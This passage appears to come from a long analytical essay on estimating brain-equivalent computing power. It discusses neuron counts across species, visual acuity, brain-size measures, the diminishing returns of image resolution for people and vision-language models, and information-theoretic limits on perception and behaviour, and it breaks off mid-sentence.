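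Smell explains little of the elephant's total neuron count. Its olfactory bulbs, which receive signals from the nose, contain about 0.9 billion neurons and weigh 42 grams, less than 1% of the brain by either measure. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues considered two other explanations for the large cerebellum. One was the very low-pitched calls that elephants use over long distances. The other, which they thought more likely, was the trunk, which has no bones or joints, can bend in any direction and has a highly sensitive tip. They called the trunk explanation speculation.

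If this explanation is right, the forum argument was partly correct, because the extra neurons do handle sensory signals, mostly touch. But they also control movement, which the argument had ruled out on the grounds that strength doesn't require a large brain. A trunk is hard to control because it can move in so many ways, however strong it is. Only elephants have trunks, so trunks can't explain why large animals in general have large brains.

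Bigger brains don't always mean more intelligence, partly because large brains tend to have large neurons. A milligram of grey matter from the cortex contains about 122,000 neurons in a mouse, 21,000 in a human and 3,700 in an elephant. So although an elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a person's, it has only a third as many neurons.

These differences affect compute estimates scaled up from part of a brain. Scaling by total neurons would give an elephant's brain three times the computing power of a human's, while scaling by cortical neurons would give it a third of a human's. The first figure is probably too high, because most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only a handful of inputs each. Moravec made a similar objection to neuron counts when he defended scaling by volume, but volume would also put the elephant ahead of humans.

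The whale's brain may be large partly to produce heat, not only to process information. Paul Manger, who helped count the whale's neurons, has proposed that whales evolved large brains to keep their nervous tissue warm, since water draws heat from a body about 90 times as fast as air at the same temperature. The minke whale's cortex has 42 cells that surround and support neurons for every neuron, and many of these cells contain proteins thought to produce heat. Other biologists think that whales' complex social lives drove the growth of their brains.

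Earlier researchers estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older method sampled too little tissue, since researchers used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Their formula relating brain mass to cortical neurons gives about 5 billion for a blue whale, less than a third of the human number. Each new count comes from a single animal, but individuals of a species usually differ by no more than about 50%, far less than the gap between whales and people.

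### Sharp eyes and small brains

The forum argument also depends on the assumption that larger animals take in more sensory data. For vision, researchers can check this by comparing animals' visual acuity, the finest detail an eye can make out. They measure it in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white lines an animal can tell apart within one degree of its field of view. Since each pair needs at least two pixels, 60 cycles per degree corresponds to about 120 pixels per degree.

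*Visual Acuity and the Evolution of Signals* (Caves, Brandley and Johnsen, 2018) collected estimates of visual acuity for roughly 600 species, some from behavioural tests and others from the spacing of light-sensitive cells in the eye. According to Duke Today's *Details That Look Sharp to People May be Blurry to Their Pets* (2018), the sharpest-sighted species sees 10,000 times as finely as the blurriest. People are near the top at about 60 cycles per degree, and Australia's wedge-tailed eagle reaches 140. People see four to seven times as finely as cats and dogs, and most insects can't resolve even one cycle per degree.

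Most birds see much less sharply than eagles. *Visual acuity in birds* (Brandley and Caves) reports a median of about 10 cycles per degree across 88 species. *Visual Acuity in Mammals* (Veilleux and Kirk, 2014) gives 0.4 to 1 for small rodents and bats, and 30 to 64 for monkeys and apes that are active by day.

The honeybee's visual acuity follows from the spacing of the facets in its eyes. If neighbouring facets point 1.6 degrees apart, a pair of dark and light lines must span at least 3.2 degrees for the bee to resolve it, so its acuity is about 0.3 cycles per degree.

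Two reviews supply most of the neuron counts to set beside these figures. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* lists the chimpanzee and the mouse, and *Arthropod spatial cognition* lists the insects:

| Animal | Acuity (cycles per degree) | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 86 billion |
| Chimpanzee | close to human | 22 billion |
| Mouse | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 million |
| Honeybee | about 0.3 | 810,000 |
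| Fruit fly | below 0.6 | 100,000 |

Visual acuity and neuron number both rise from insects to people, but they are only loosely related. A chimpanzee sees about as sharply as a person but has a quarter as many neurons. A mouse has 700 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, yet the acuity of both is more than 100 times lower than a person's. An eagle gets more than five times as many pixels as a person from the same patch of a scene, though its brain is a small fraction of the size.

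Acuity is an incomplete measure of sensory input. It describes the sharpest part of the eye, which in people is the fovea and covers very little of the visual field. It also leaves out smell and touch, which matter more to a mouse than fine visual detail does. Caves noted that the brain can sharpen the image from the eye, for example by enhancing edges, so an animal may notice things that a blurred photograph would hide.

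Comparing people with macaque monkeys avoids some of these problems, because both have sharp daylight vision. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report that macaques and baboons have 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons. Vision takes up about half of a macaque's cortex and 20–30% of a person's. If neurons are spread roughly evenly across the cortex, a macaque uses 0.5 to 1.5 billion for vision and a person uses 3 to 5 billion, which is two to ten times as many for a similar visual input. So the amount of input can't be the only thing that determines how much brain tissue is used for vision. People may do more with what they see, which would fit the suggestion that big brains are for hard problems, or human visual cortex may have grown along with the rest of the brain.

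Some published work still supports the link between senses and brain size. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* suggests that some brains may be larger because they process information from larger sense organs. *A Review of Effects of Environment on Brain Size in Insects* concludes that the balance between vision and smell affects relative brain size in both fruit flies and primates, but that learning, memory and social life matter too.

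### More copies of the same circuit

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, explained more broadly what the extra tissue in large brains does. Some of the difference in size comes from larger neurons, which large animals need for basic physical reasons. Larger brains also contain more copies of the same circuits. For example, a brain with one edge-detecting circuit for each patch of the visual field can divide the field into smaller patches by adding more of these circuits. The extra circuits make the picture more detailed, but they still only detect edges.

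Chittka told Live Science, in *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, that larger brains often show "just an endless repetition of the same neural circuits over and over". Chittka and Niven thought that this repetition adds precision, parallel processing and storage, but is unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour. How the brain is divided into modules, and how these connect, may matter more.

The evidence came mainly from insects. Bees and other insects have complex societies and a wide range of movements, and simulated neural networks suggest that counting small numbers, paying attention and sorting things into categories may take very few neurons. Some wasps and beetles with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer can fly, mate and search for hosts. This doesn't show that insects do these things as well or as flexibly as mammals. For instance, the honeybees that matched flower pictures in a maze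 may have relied on a few simple features.

In *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition*, Farnworth and Montgomery (2024) accept that brain size mostly reflects repeated circuits, but they give repetition a larger role. Once a circuit has been copied, the copy can change while the original keeps doing its job. In fruit flies, duplicated circuits for detecting pheromones have become tuned to new ones. One group of tropical American butterflies has about eight times as many neurons as its relatives in the mushroom bodies, the learning centres of an insect's brain, though the layout of its brain has otherwise hardly changed. These butterflies rely on long-term memory to return to the same pollen sources over a long adult life.

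Artificial neural networks are another reason to doubt that repeating the same parts adds only detail. Engineers have made language models more capable largely by adding units of the same kind and training them on more text, and larger models can do tasks that smaller ones can't. This shows that a system built from repeated parts can gain new abilities as it grows, though not that brains gain them in the same way.

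Brains can also change in important ways without changing size. Two closely related fruit fly species have nearly the same courtship circuits, but a pheromone that excites the relevant neurons in one species inhibits them in the other. Farnworth and Montgomery call this reconditioning. Another kind of change, restructuring, alters which neurons connect. Neither is likely to change a brain's volume noticeably, and a compute estimate based on neuron or synapse counts would miss both, at least where the number of connections stays the same.

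Among animals with similar brains, a larger brain does seem to help with learning. For *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (2021), Collado, Montaner and colleagues caught 120 wild bees of 16 species and taught them that either a blue or a yellow strip carried sugar. After seven rounds of training, they offered both strips without sugar. The bees went to the right colour first 64% of the time on average, and species with heavier brains did better. The evidence was weaker for brain weight relative to body size. Collado and colleagues left out another 45 bees that ignored the task or didn't complete it, so the result covers only species willing to take part.

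### Which brain measures predict problem-solving

The best-known attempt to separate intelligence from body size is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison defined in 1973. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. With masses in grams, the usual formula is:

**EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))**

The exponent means an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of about 7, the highest of any species. An African elephant has an EQ of 1.3, and the formula gives about 0.6 for a minke whale of average mass (6.76 tonnes).

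The forum argument assumes that intelligence follows EQ, so the brain growth that comes with a larger body adds no intelligence and must serve some other purpose. But elephants have about the same EQ as camels and squirrels, even though elephants cooperate to get food and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly. If the brain growth that comes with a larger body does add some intelligence, the first step of the argument is wrong.

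Herculano-Houzel and colleagues prefer to count neurons in the cortex, regardless of body size. On this measure, people come first with 16.3 billion. Gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion, chimpanzees 8 billion and elephants 5.6 billion. These counts fit the similar abilities of great apes and elephants better than EQ does.

Neuron counts may also explain how some birds can solve problems that were once thought to need a much larger brain. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. A grey parrot has 1.57 billion neurons in its whole brain, more than 20 times as many as a mouse.

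In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species of birds and mammals on two tests of self-control. In one, the animal learned to find food under a particular cup, then watched the experimenter move the food to another cup and had to resist going back to the first. In the other, food lay inside a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to an open end without first trying to grab it through the wall. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, primates with larger brains did better on these tests, and absolute brain volume was the measure that mattered. The same review reports that relative brain size predicted problem-solving in 39 species of carnivore, so the best measure depends on the animals and the task.

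Chappell describes a study in which birds with larger brains did better than other birds on a self-control task, yet the birds performed as well as primates with far larger brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that great tits succeeded at the tube task 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. A great tit's brain is a thousandth the volume of a chimpanzee's. Either great tits have remarkable self-control for their size, or the tube task takes very little brainpower.

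The tests may not all measure the same thing. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed results from five tasks that researchers had all described as tests of inhibition. The scores fell into two groups, which suggests at least two separate abilities. They also distinguish between stopping a movement and giving up a reward now for a better one later. They think only the second requires an animal to imagine a situation that isn't in front of it.

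Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron counts are too noisy to predict what a species can do. They dispute the idea that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys and therefore a monkey-like mind. In their view, only one study so far has combined measured neuron counts with statistics that account for how closely species are related. That study found that neuron counts predict how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding, but absolute and relative measures both predicted it.

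Comparisons within a species give mixed results too. Guppies bred for larger brains perform better on some tests, but researchers found no such effect in laboratory mice with more neurons. In people, the effect seems moderate and differs between the sexes.

Caspar and colleagues also found that body size explains 78–82% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, about 90% among primates and 60% among birds. They suggest this may be partly because larger bodies require more sensory and motor processing. The forum argument is similar but leaves out movement. Humans have about as many forebrain neurons as expected for a primate of their size, so some of the human total may also reflect the demands of a large body. The correlation can't show how much, because large primates may use the extra neurons for other things.

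In a previous paper, one of their objections to neuron counts was that whales had more cortical neurons than people but no greater intelligence. They withdrew this example after the new minke whale count appeared.

Among related animals with similarly built brains, those with more neurons tend to behave more flexibly. Comparisons between species give no reliable way to infer intelligence from neuron counts when brains are very different, let alone to estimate how much computing power a computer would need to match a brain.

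### What subtracting the senses would save

Even if the forum argument were right about people, it would lower a compute estimate by less than it seems. Suppose the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and computation is spread evenly through it. If vision accounts for a quarter of the total, removing it leaves 7.5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Vision, hearing and touch together take up 68% of the macaque neocortex, and removing the same share of the brain's computation would leave about a third. Removing the senses would lower the estimate tenfold only if they used 90% of the brain's computing power. By comparison, Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000.

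The bee's brain is a useful check because its visual areas are easy to separate from the rest. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts about 430,000 of the bee's 810,000 neurons, or 53%, in the optic lobes. The share of a brain used for vision doesn't follow intelligence in any simple way, since it is about half in both the bee's brain and the macaque's cortex but much lower in the human cortex.

Leaving out the cerebellum could make a larger difference, depending on whether the estimate scales with neuron count or brain mass. The cerebellum contains 80% of a person's neurons, so excluding it would cut a neuron-based estimate fivefold. A mass-based estimate would change little, because the cerebellum is a much smaller share of the brain's mass. The cerebellum also does more than handle sensation and movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that it exchanges signals with the whole cortex,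 including the prefrontal areas involved in planning.

All these subtractions assume that the rest of the brain could work without the part removed. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) question whether some regions are general-purpose computers whose thinking can be detached from sensing, movement and emotion. The mouse V1 neurons that responded to movement as well as pictures support their doubts. Farnworth and Montgomery do distinguish circuits that only perceive from circuits that combine perception with memory, because evolution can act on them differently, but they add that all behaviour depends on both kinds of circuit.

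People born blind are intelligent without sight, but their visual cortex takes on other work, so they don't show that intelligence could do without that tissue. Language models are better evidence for subtracting vision's share from the estimate of computing power, because models trained only on text can hold conversations and write programs without a visual system. This fits Turing's guess that thinking uses only a small part of the brain's capacity. However, people who could see wrote most of that text, so some of the work of vision had already gone into the training data.

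How much a designer can leave out also depends on what the machine has to do. A machine that only answers written questions may need no vision, but general intelligence also includes reading a map and working out how a broken device fits together. A designer could replace the visual cortex with a more efficient program, but this would save at most the visual cortex's share of the brain's computing power.

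## Recognition from few pixels: why extra resolution adds less and less

A designer can also save computing power by giving a machine coarser vision instead of no vision. Halving the resolution in each direction cuts the work of the early stages of vision to about a quarter. Experiments on people and neural networks suggest that most of the missing pixels contribute little to naming what a picture shows.

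### Scenes from 32 by 32 pixels

*How many pixels make an image?* (Torralba, 2009) found that people can tell what kind of scene a colour photograph shows when it is only 32 by 32 pixels. They could also name four or five of the objects in it with 80% accuracy. Google's image-search thumbnails at the time had about 13 times as many pixels as these images.

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman measured how scene recognition changes with resolution. Six people sorted 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, forest or street, with no time limit. Each photograph appeared at one of five resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 256 by 256 pixels, and the researchers enlarged and smoothed the small ones so that blockiness wouldn't hinder recognition. Accuracy was only 7% lower at 32 by 32 pixels than at 256 by 256, although the smaller images had a sixty-fourth as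 many pixels. Below 32 by 32, accuracy fell rapidly.

Six other people did the same task with grey pictures and needed about 64 by 64 pixels. A colour pixel has three numbers and a grey pixel has one, so the totals are similar, at 3,072 numbers in colour and 4,096 in grey.

In another test, four people looked for cars in colour photographs whose shorter side was 32 pixels. They missed about 10% of the cars but still clearly outperformed the best computer programs of the time, which used the full-resolution pictures.

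People manage this partly by using context. In an example from Torralba's study, shown in xcorr's *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), an observer correctly labelled a sink that covered about 8 by 4 pixels. Objects that small are unrecognisable when cut out of the picture. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) tested context separately by hiding an object in a low-resolution picture and showing people only its surroundings. People identified the hidden object about as often as when they saw the object alone.

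These pictures had about two and a half times as many pixels as the honeybee's 20-by-20 view in the maze. The results cover only recognition, and Torralba and colleagues point out that other visual tasks need more resolution.

### What image classifiers gain from larger pictures

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, measured the gain for image classifiers by doubling the resolution in each direction, starting from the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy here is the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first choice of label is correct:

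| Network | FLOP per picture (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 0.6 → 2.2 | 70.6% → 72.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.3 → 1.2 | 72.0% → 74.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 → 16.4 | 76.0% → 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 → 1.9 | 77.3% → 79.1% |

Four times the pixels took about four times the computation and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. But resolution wasn't an unusually poor use of computation, since for similar amounts, making ResNet-50 four times as deep gave 78.1% accuracy and doubling its width gave 77.7%. Increasing depth, width and resolution together gave the highest accuracy, 78.8%, probably because a network needs more layers and features to make use of a larger picture.

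Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, trained networks of many sizes on pictures from 128 to 448 pixels across. They found diminishing returns beyond 320 by 320 pixels and advised increasing resolution more slowly than Tan and Le had recommended. Both studies used ImageNet, where the object to name usually fills much of the picture, so they provide little evidence about finding small things.

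### Throwing away visual tokens

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models. Such a model divides a picture into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which its language model processes along with the words of the question. *Decoupled Similarity for Task-Aware Token Pruning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one widely used model turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 tokens, and that some later ones use 2,880. The paper calls these tokens highly redundant, and many researchers have tried to save computation by removing or merging some of them.

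Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared four such methods with simply shrinking the picture. They used Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, and eight tests. The results for shrinking include a test of whether an object is present (POPE), one of general questions (MMBench), one of reading text (OCRBench) and one of reading charts (ChartQA):

| Visual tokens kept | Average of eight tests, relative to full resolution | POPE | MMBench | OCRBench | ChartQA |
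|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 88.4 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| 25% | 91% | 86.2 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| 11% | 78% | 82.9 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 24.8 |
| 6% | 71% | 79.5 | 66.4 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| 4% | 66% | 78.8 | 62.0 | 32.3 | 11.7 |
| 1% | 55% | 72.8 | 51.6 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

With a sixteenth of the tokens, the model kept about 84% of its score on general questions but only 16% of its score on charts. Some of the remaining score came from guessing, since POPE questions have only two possible answers. Shrinking the image beat all four more sophisticated methods on average. With a quarter of the tokens, shrinking kept 91% of the full score, while those methods kept 83 to 85%. Liao and colleagues concluded that many questions in general tests need no fine detail, so these tests are a poor way to judge methods designed to preserve it. On charts, selecting tokens often worked better than shrinking,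 presumably because the important details are in a few places.

*VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. Cutting the tokens to a quarter left the model's score on questions about everyday scenes almost unchanged (68.6 before and 68.8 after), while its score on charts fell from 79.8 to 62.9. But its score on scanned documents fell only from 95.1 to 94.3, probably because the scans were large enough for the print to stay legible.

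They then trained the model to process a small version of the picture first and request the full-size version when needed. This restored the chart score to 79.8, and across nine tests the model used about half the visual tokens. For charts, it usually requested the full-size version, so it processed more tokens than if it had started with that version.

A model also needs more visual processing for longer answers. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed all the visual tokens partway through a model's layers. Single-token answers, such as a choice between options, got only gradually worse as the removal moved to earlier layers. Captions for the same pictures got much worse, because the model uses the picture again as it writes each word.

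Tokens that look useless may still matter. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that keeping tokens with no clear link to anything nameable in the picture sometimes maintained or improved a model's performance.

A levelling-off can also come from the model's design. *VisualOverload* (2025) tested models on crowded scenes at resolutions from 640 by 480 pixels to 4K, which has about 27 times as many pixels. The models kept getting better at reading text as resolution rose, but their performance on other tasks levelled off after about 2 million pixels. The models shrink pictures much larger than that before processing them, so they never received most of the extra detail. The paper predicts that models without this limit would keep improving.

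*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) covers a wider range, with 26 models and pictures from 224 pixels wide to 8K. For a substantial fraction of questions, neither larger models nor more visual tokens ever helped, and the skill a question required predicted whether they would. Two families of models gained about equally from a larger language model but very differently from more visual tokens. The value of extra resolution therefore depends on the model as well as on the picture and the question.

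### Neighbouring pixels are partly predictable

Extra resolution adds less and less partly because a new pixel can usually be predicted to some extent from the pixels around it, and only the unpredictable part is new information. In a photograph of a wall, for example, each pixel has nearly the same colour as its neighbours, so it adds little.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated how large this part is. They trained networks to predict each colour value in a picture from the values before it. Larger networks made better predictions, but the improvement followed a curve that flattened towards a floor. The floor is an estimate of the picture's entropy, the average number of bits needed to store such a picture with the best possible compression. Converted to bits, their estimates are:

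| Picture size | Colour values | Bits without compression | Estimated entropy (bits) | Entropy per colour value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | 1,536 | 870 | 4.5 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 6,144 | 2,900 | 3.8 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 24,576 | 9,800 | 3.2 |

At 32 by 32 pixels, about 60% of the uncompressed bits are redundant. The information per value falls slowly as pictures get sharper, so each fourfold increase in pixels still brings about 3.4 times as much information. Predictability therefore explains only a small part of the diminishing returns at these sizes. The amount of information also varies from picture to picture. *ResVision* (2026) notes that two images with the same pixel dimensions can contain very different amounts of fine structure.

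Most of the information in a picture has little to do with what people would say about it. Henighan and colleagues used their models to measure how much information a 32-by-32 picture shares with its caption. They found about 12 bits, which is as much as two or three words contain and roughly a thousandth of the picture's estimated entropy. The figure would be higher with better models, though many captions on the web have little connection with their pictures.

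However, a small amount of information can matter a lot. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their networks to label ImageNet photographs, larger networks kept doing better, even at sizes where their pixel predictions had almost stopped improving. The last few bits of information in a picture apparently included much of what the networks needed to recognise objects.

### Twice the information takes 17 times the signal

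Noise is another reason. Light arrives as photons, whose number varies randomly from moment to moment, so even a perfect receptor can't measure brightness exactly. If the signal and the noise both follow a bell curve, the most one measurement can convey is:

**information in bits = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)**

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is signal power divided by noise power. An SNR of 15 gives 2 bits and an SNR of 255 gives 4, so doubling the information takes 17 times the signal power. At high ratios, each extra bit takes about four times as much power as the one before.

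Two receptors with an SNR of 15 each would also give 4 bits together, using only twice the power, if their signals were independent. This favours an eye with many moderately good receptors over one with a few excellent ones. But neighbouring receptors receive light from neighbouring parts of a scene, so their signals are rarely independent.

Noise and predictability together limit what fine detail can add. Torralba and colleagues mention a well-known property of photographs: the power in their detail falls with the square of its fineness. Detail twice as fine therefore has a quarter of the power. If the total light stays the same, the noise doesn't shrink with it, so the SNR also falls to a quarter. Suppose the coarsest detail in a picture has an SNR of 255 and each finer level has four times as many elements:

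| Level of detail | Elements | SNR | Bits per element | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | 1 | 255 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 times finer | 4 | 64 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 4 times finer | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 8 times finer | 64 | 4 | 1.2 | 74 |
| 16 times finer | 256 | 1 | 0.5 | 128 |
| 32 times finer | 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 165 |

Each level has four times as many elements as the one before. At first, each level adds three times as much information as the previous level added, but by the last row it adds only 1.3 times as much. At still finer levels, each step adds about the same amount as the last, although it requires four times as many pixels. Brighter light moves this point to a finer level but doesn't remove it.

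### A label holds about ten bits

Even if a sharper picture contains much more information, a short answer can't convey it. Choosing one of 1,000 labels conveys at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, whatever the resolution of the picture. Choosing one of Torralba's 15 kinds of scene conveys at most 3.9 bits.

This limit helps explain the small gains Tan and Le measured. If ResNet-50's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, its answers would convey about 6.8 bits at the standard resolution and 7.0 bits at double the resolution. The network would take in more than 450,000 additional numbers per picture, and its answer would convey about 0.2 bits more. A caption can convey more than a label, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that captions depend more on continued access to the visual tokens.

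The input also limits recognition, because processing a signal can't add information about its source, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a blurred photograph leaves it equally likely that a number plate ends in 3 or 8, no sharpening program can determine which is right. A program could draw a crisp 8, but only as a guess based on prior information about number plates. The people who recognised an 8-by-4-pixel sink also used prior knowledge about which objects appear in which rooms.

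At very low resolution, the picture limits how accurate an answer can be. Once the picture contains everything needed to choose the right answer, more pixels can't raise that limit. They may still make the answer easier to compute, so a real network can keep getting more accurate at resolutions where a perfect observer would no longer improve.

### Most past data doesn't help predict the future

Watching for longer also has diminishing returns. William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby showed this in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), a study of how much a record of the past reveals about the future.

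Let S(T) be the entropy of everything observed over a time T. It can be split into two parts:

**S(T) = S₀T + S₁(T)**

The first part grows in proportion to time, and the second grows more slowly. The information that a past of length T gives about a future of length T′ is the entropy of each taken separately minus the entropy of the two together:

**S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)**

The parts proportional to time cancel, since S₀T + S₀T′ equals S₀(T + T′). For a very long future, only S₁(T) remains. The information useful for prediction therefore grows more slowly than the total data, and its share shrinks towards zero.

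Each flip of a nearly fair coin provides almost one bit, so a million flips provide almost a million bits. But if the coin's exact bias is unknown, the only thing in the record that helps predict later flips is the estimate of the bias. Apart from a constant, this predictive information is ½ log₂ T bits after T flips. That is about 5 bits after 1,000 flips and 10 bits after a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles it. For a process with K unknown parameters, it is (K/2) log₂ T. For some more complicated processes, it grows faster, as a power of T, but still more slowly than T.

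The theorem is about longer observation, so it doesn't directly show that sharper eyes have diminishing returns. It also assumes that the statistics of the world stay the same. An animal that moves to a new forest has new things to learn, and a predator needs to know where its prey is now, even if it has hunted many times before. Still, the result explains why the number of bits an animal takes in over its life is a poor measure of what it can learn from them.

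### What flies pay for information

Animals also use more energy to gather extra information. Jeremy Niven, John Anderson and Simon Laughlin measured this in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (2007). They recorded from the same type of photoreceptor in four fly species, exposed the cells to the same flickering lights, and estimated how much energy each cell used.

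The photoreceptors' highest information rates ranged from about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to about 1,000 in the much larger flesh fly *Sarcophaga carnaria*. Faster photoreceptors used more energy per bit, so five times the information took more than five times the energy. A cell that responds faster and more precisely has to let more charged particles through its membrane, then use energy to pump them back out.

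A photoreceptor also uses energy in the dark, about 20% of its maximum, to stay ready to respond. A single cell therefore uses less energy per bit as the light gets brighter, because it spreads this fixed energy use over more information. But a high-performance photoreceptor has a higher fixed energy use, so an animal spends energy on that capacity even when it isn't using it.

Niven and colleagues concluded that these costs strongly penalise unnecessary capacity. If so, unusually sharp eyes probably give an animal some benefit that its ancestors needed to survive. The diminishing returns in recognising pictures therefore can't fully measure the value of extra resolution.

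### How compute grows with resolution

The extra computation a machine needs to process a sharper picture depends on the machine's design. A convolutional network needs about four times the computation when the resolution doubles in each direction, and the same is probably roughly true of the repeated circuits in a brain's early visual areas.

Vision-language models use attention, which compares every token with every other one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the cost of these comparisons grows with the square of the number of image patches. Doubling the resolution gives four times the tokens and so sixteen times the pairs. But models also do a lot of work on each token separately. Yang and colleagues give the total as:

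**FLOP = T × (4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm)**

Here T is the number of layers, n the number of tokens, d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and m the width of a larger intermediate layer. Only the middle term grows with the square of n.

With d at 4,000 and m at 11,000, roughly the dimensions of a language model with 7 billion parameters, doubling the resolution from 576 tokens to 2,304 multiplies the total computation by only about 4.4. Above about 19,000 tokens, the pairwise comparisons account for most of the computation, and the effect of doubling the resolution approaches a sixteenfold increase as the number of tokens grows.

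The computation needed for training can grow much faster with resolution if the goal is to capture everything in a picture. Henighan and colleagues' curves imply that bringing a network within about 1.4 bits of the best possible prediction would take about 2,000 petaflop-days for 8-by-8 pictures, 10¹⁰ for 16-by-16 pictures and 10²⁶ for 32-by-32 ones. A petaflop-day is the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day. These are long extrapolations, and Henighan and colleagues don't expect practical tasks to need such a model, just as the people who recognised scenes at 32 by 32 pixels didn't need to predict every pixel.

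### When detail is worth its cost

Unlike naming a scene, searching for small or distant things keeps benefiting from extra resolution. A rabbit 30 centimetres long and 500 metres away spans about 4 pixels at the sharpest human resolution and nearly 10 at a wedge-tailed eagle's. In clear air, the eagle can get the same number of pixels on a rabbit from 2.3 times as far away as a human can, so it can search 5.4 times as much ground from one place, the same factor as its advantage in pixels. The benefit grows in proportion to the number of pixels until the eagle can see more ground than it can reach.

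An average over many pictures can also hide sudden gains. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer identify the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next one down, the share of people who got it right fell by an average of 71 percentage points. This drop happens at different resolutions for different pictures, so their average can form a smooth curve even if every picture has a sharp threshold. An animal that has to tell a snake from a stick may therefore gain a great deal from a slightly better eye if the extra detail takes it past the threshold, and nothing otherwise.

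Human eyes reduce the amount of visual data to process by limiting fine detail to the fovea and moving to wherever detail is needed. Covering a visual field of roughly 180 by 130 degrees at foveal sharpness would take over 300 million pixels, while the two optic nerves together have only about two million fibres. Yang and colleagues' model similarly uses a sharper picture only when necessary, but it has to take the whole picture again instead of looking more closely at one part.

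Low resolution can also make a picture harder to interpret. *Motion Parallax Improves Object Recognition in the Presence of Clutter*, a study of what people might see with a visual prosthesis, reports that the median recognition rate for objects on a plain background was 100% at 480 by 480 pixels and 50% at 20 by 20. Adding background clutter to the 20-by-20 pictures lowered the rate to 30%, and adding more lowered it to 10%. A coarse picture loses much of the edge and texture detail that helps separate an object from its background, so the viewer has to work out which blobs belong together.

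Context can help with that, but it can also mislead. In one demonstration, people confidently described a blurred picture as a street with cars and buildings, but in the sharp version the buildings were furniture. A machine with a coarse camera would have to rely on general knowledge in the same way, and storing and applying that knowledge could use up some of the computing power saved by using fewer pixels.

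## Ten bits per second: how little of the input reaches behaviour

Naming which of 1,000 objects is in a picture conveys about 10 bits, however sharp the picture is. Zheng and Meister (2024) draw on almost a century of experiments in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to argue that people convey only about 10 bits per second in almost anything they do, from typing to playing video games. But people's eyes can take in more than a billion bits per second. If Zheng and Meister are right, we can infer very little from an animal's sensory capacity about how much information it acts on.

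### Measuring behaviour in bits

Behavioural throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which an animal's actions reflect distinctions that matter to its task. Without a task, the rate would depend on how finely a researcher measured the movements. A record of someone scratching a toe contains more bits if it is accurate to a micrometre than to a centimetre, although the behaviour is the same. For a typist, it matters which key they press, but not whether they hold it down for 91 or 92 milliseconds.

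Zheng and Meister use this formula:

**I = H(A) − H(A|C)**

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context, including the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, an observer with the same manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts as information.

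An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Choosing freely among 30 keys would convey about 5 bits per keystroke, which would make 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, as Claude Shannon estimated in 1951. The typist's throughput is therefore:

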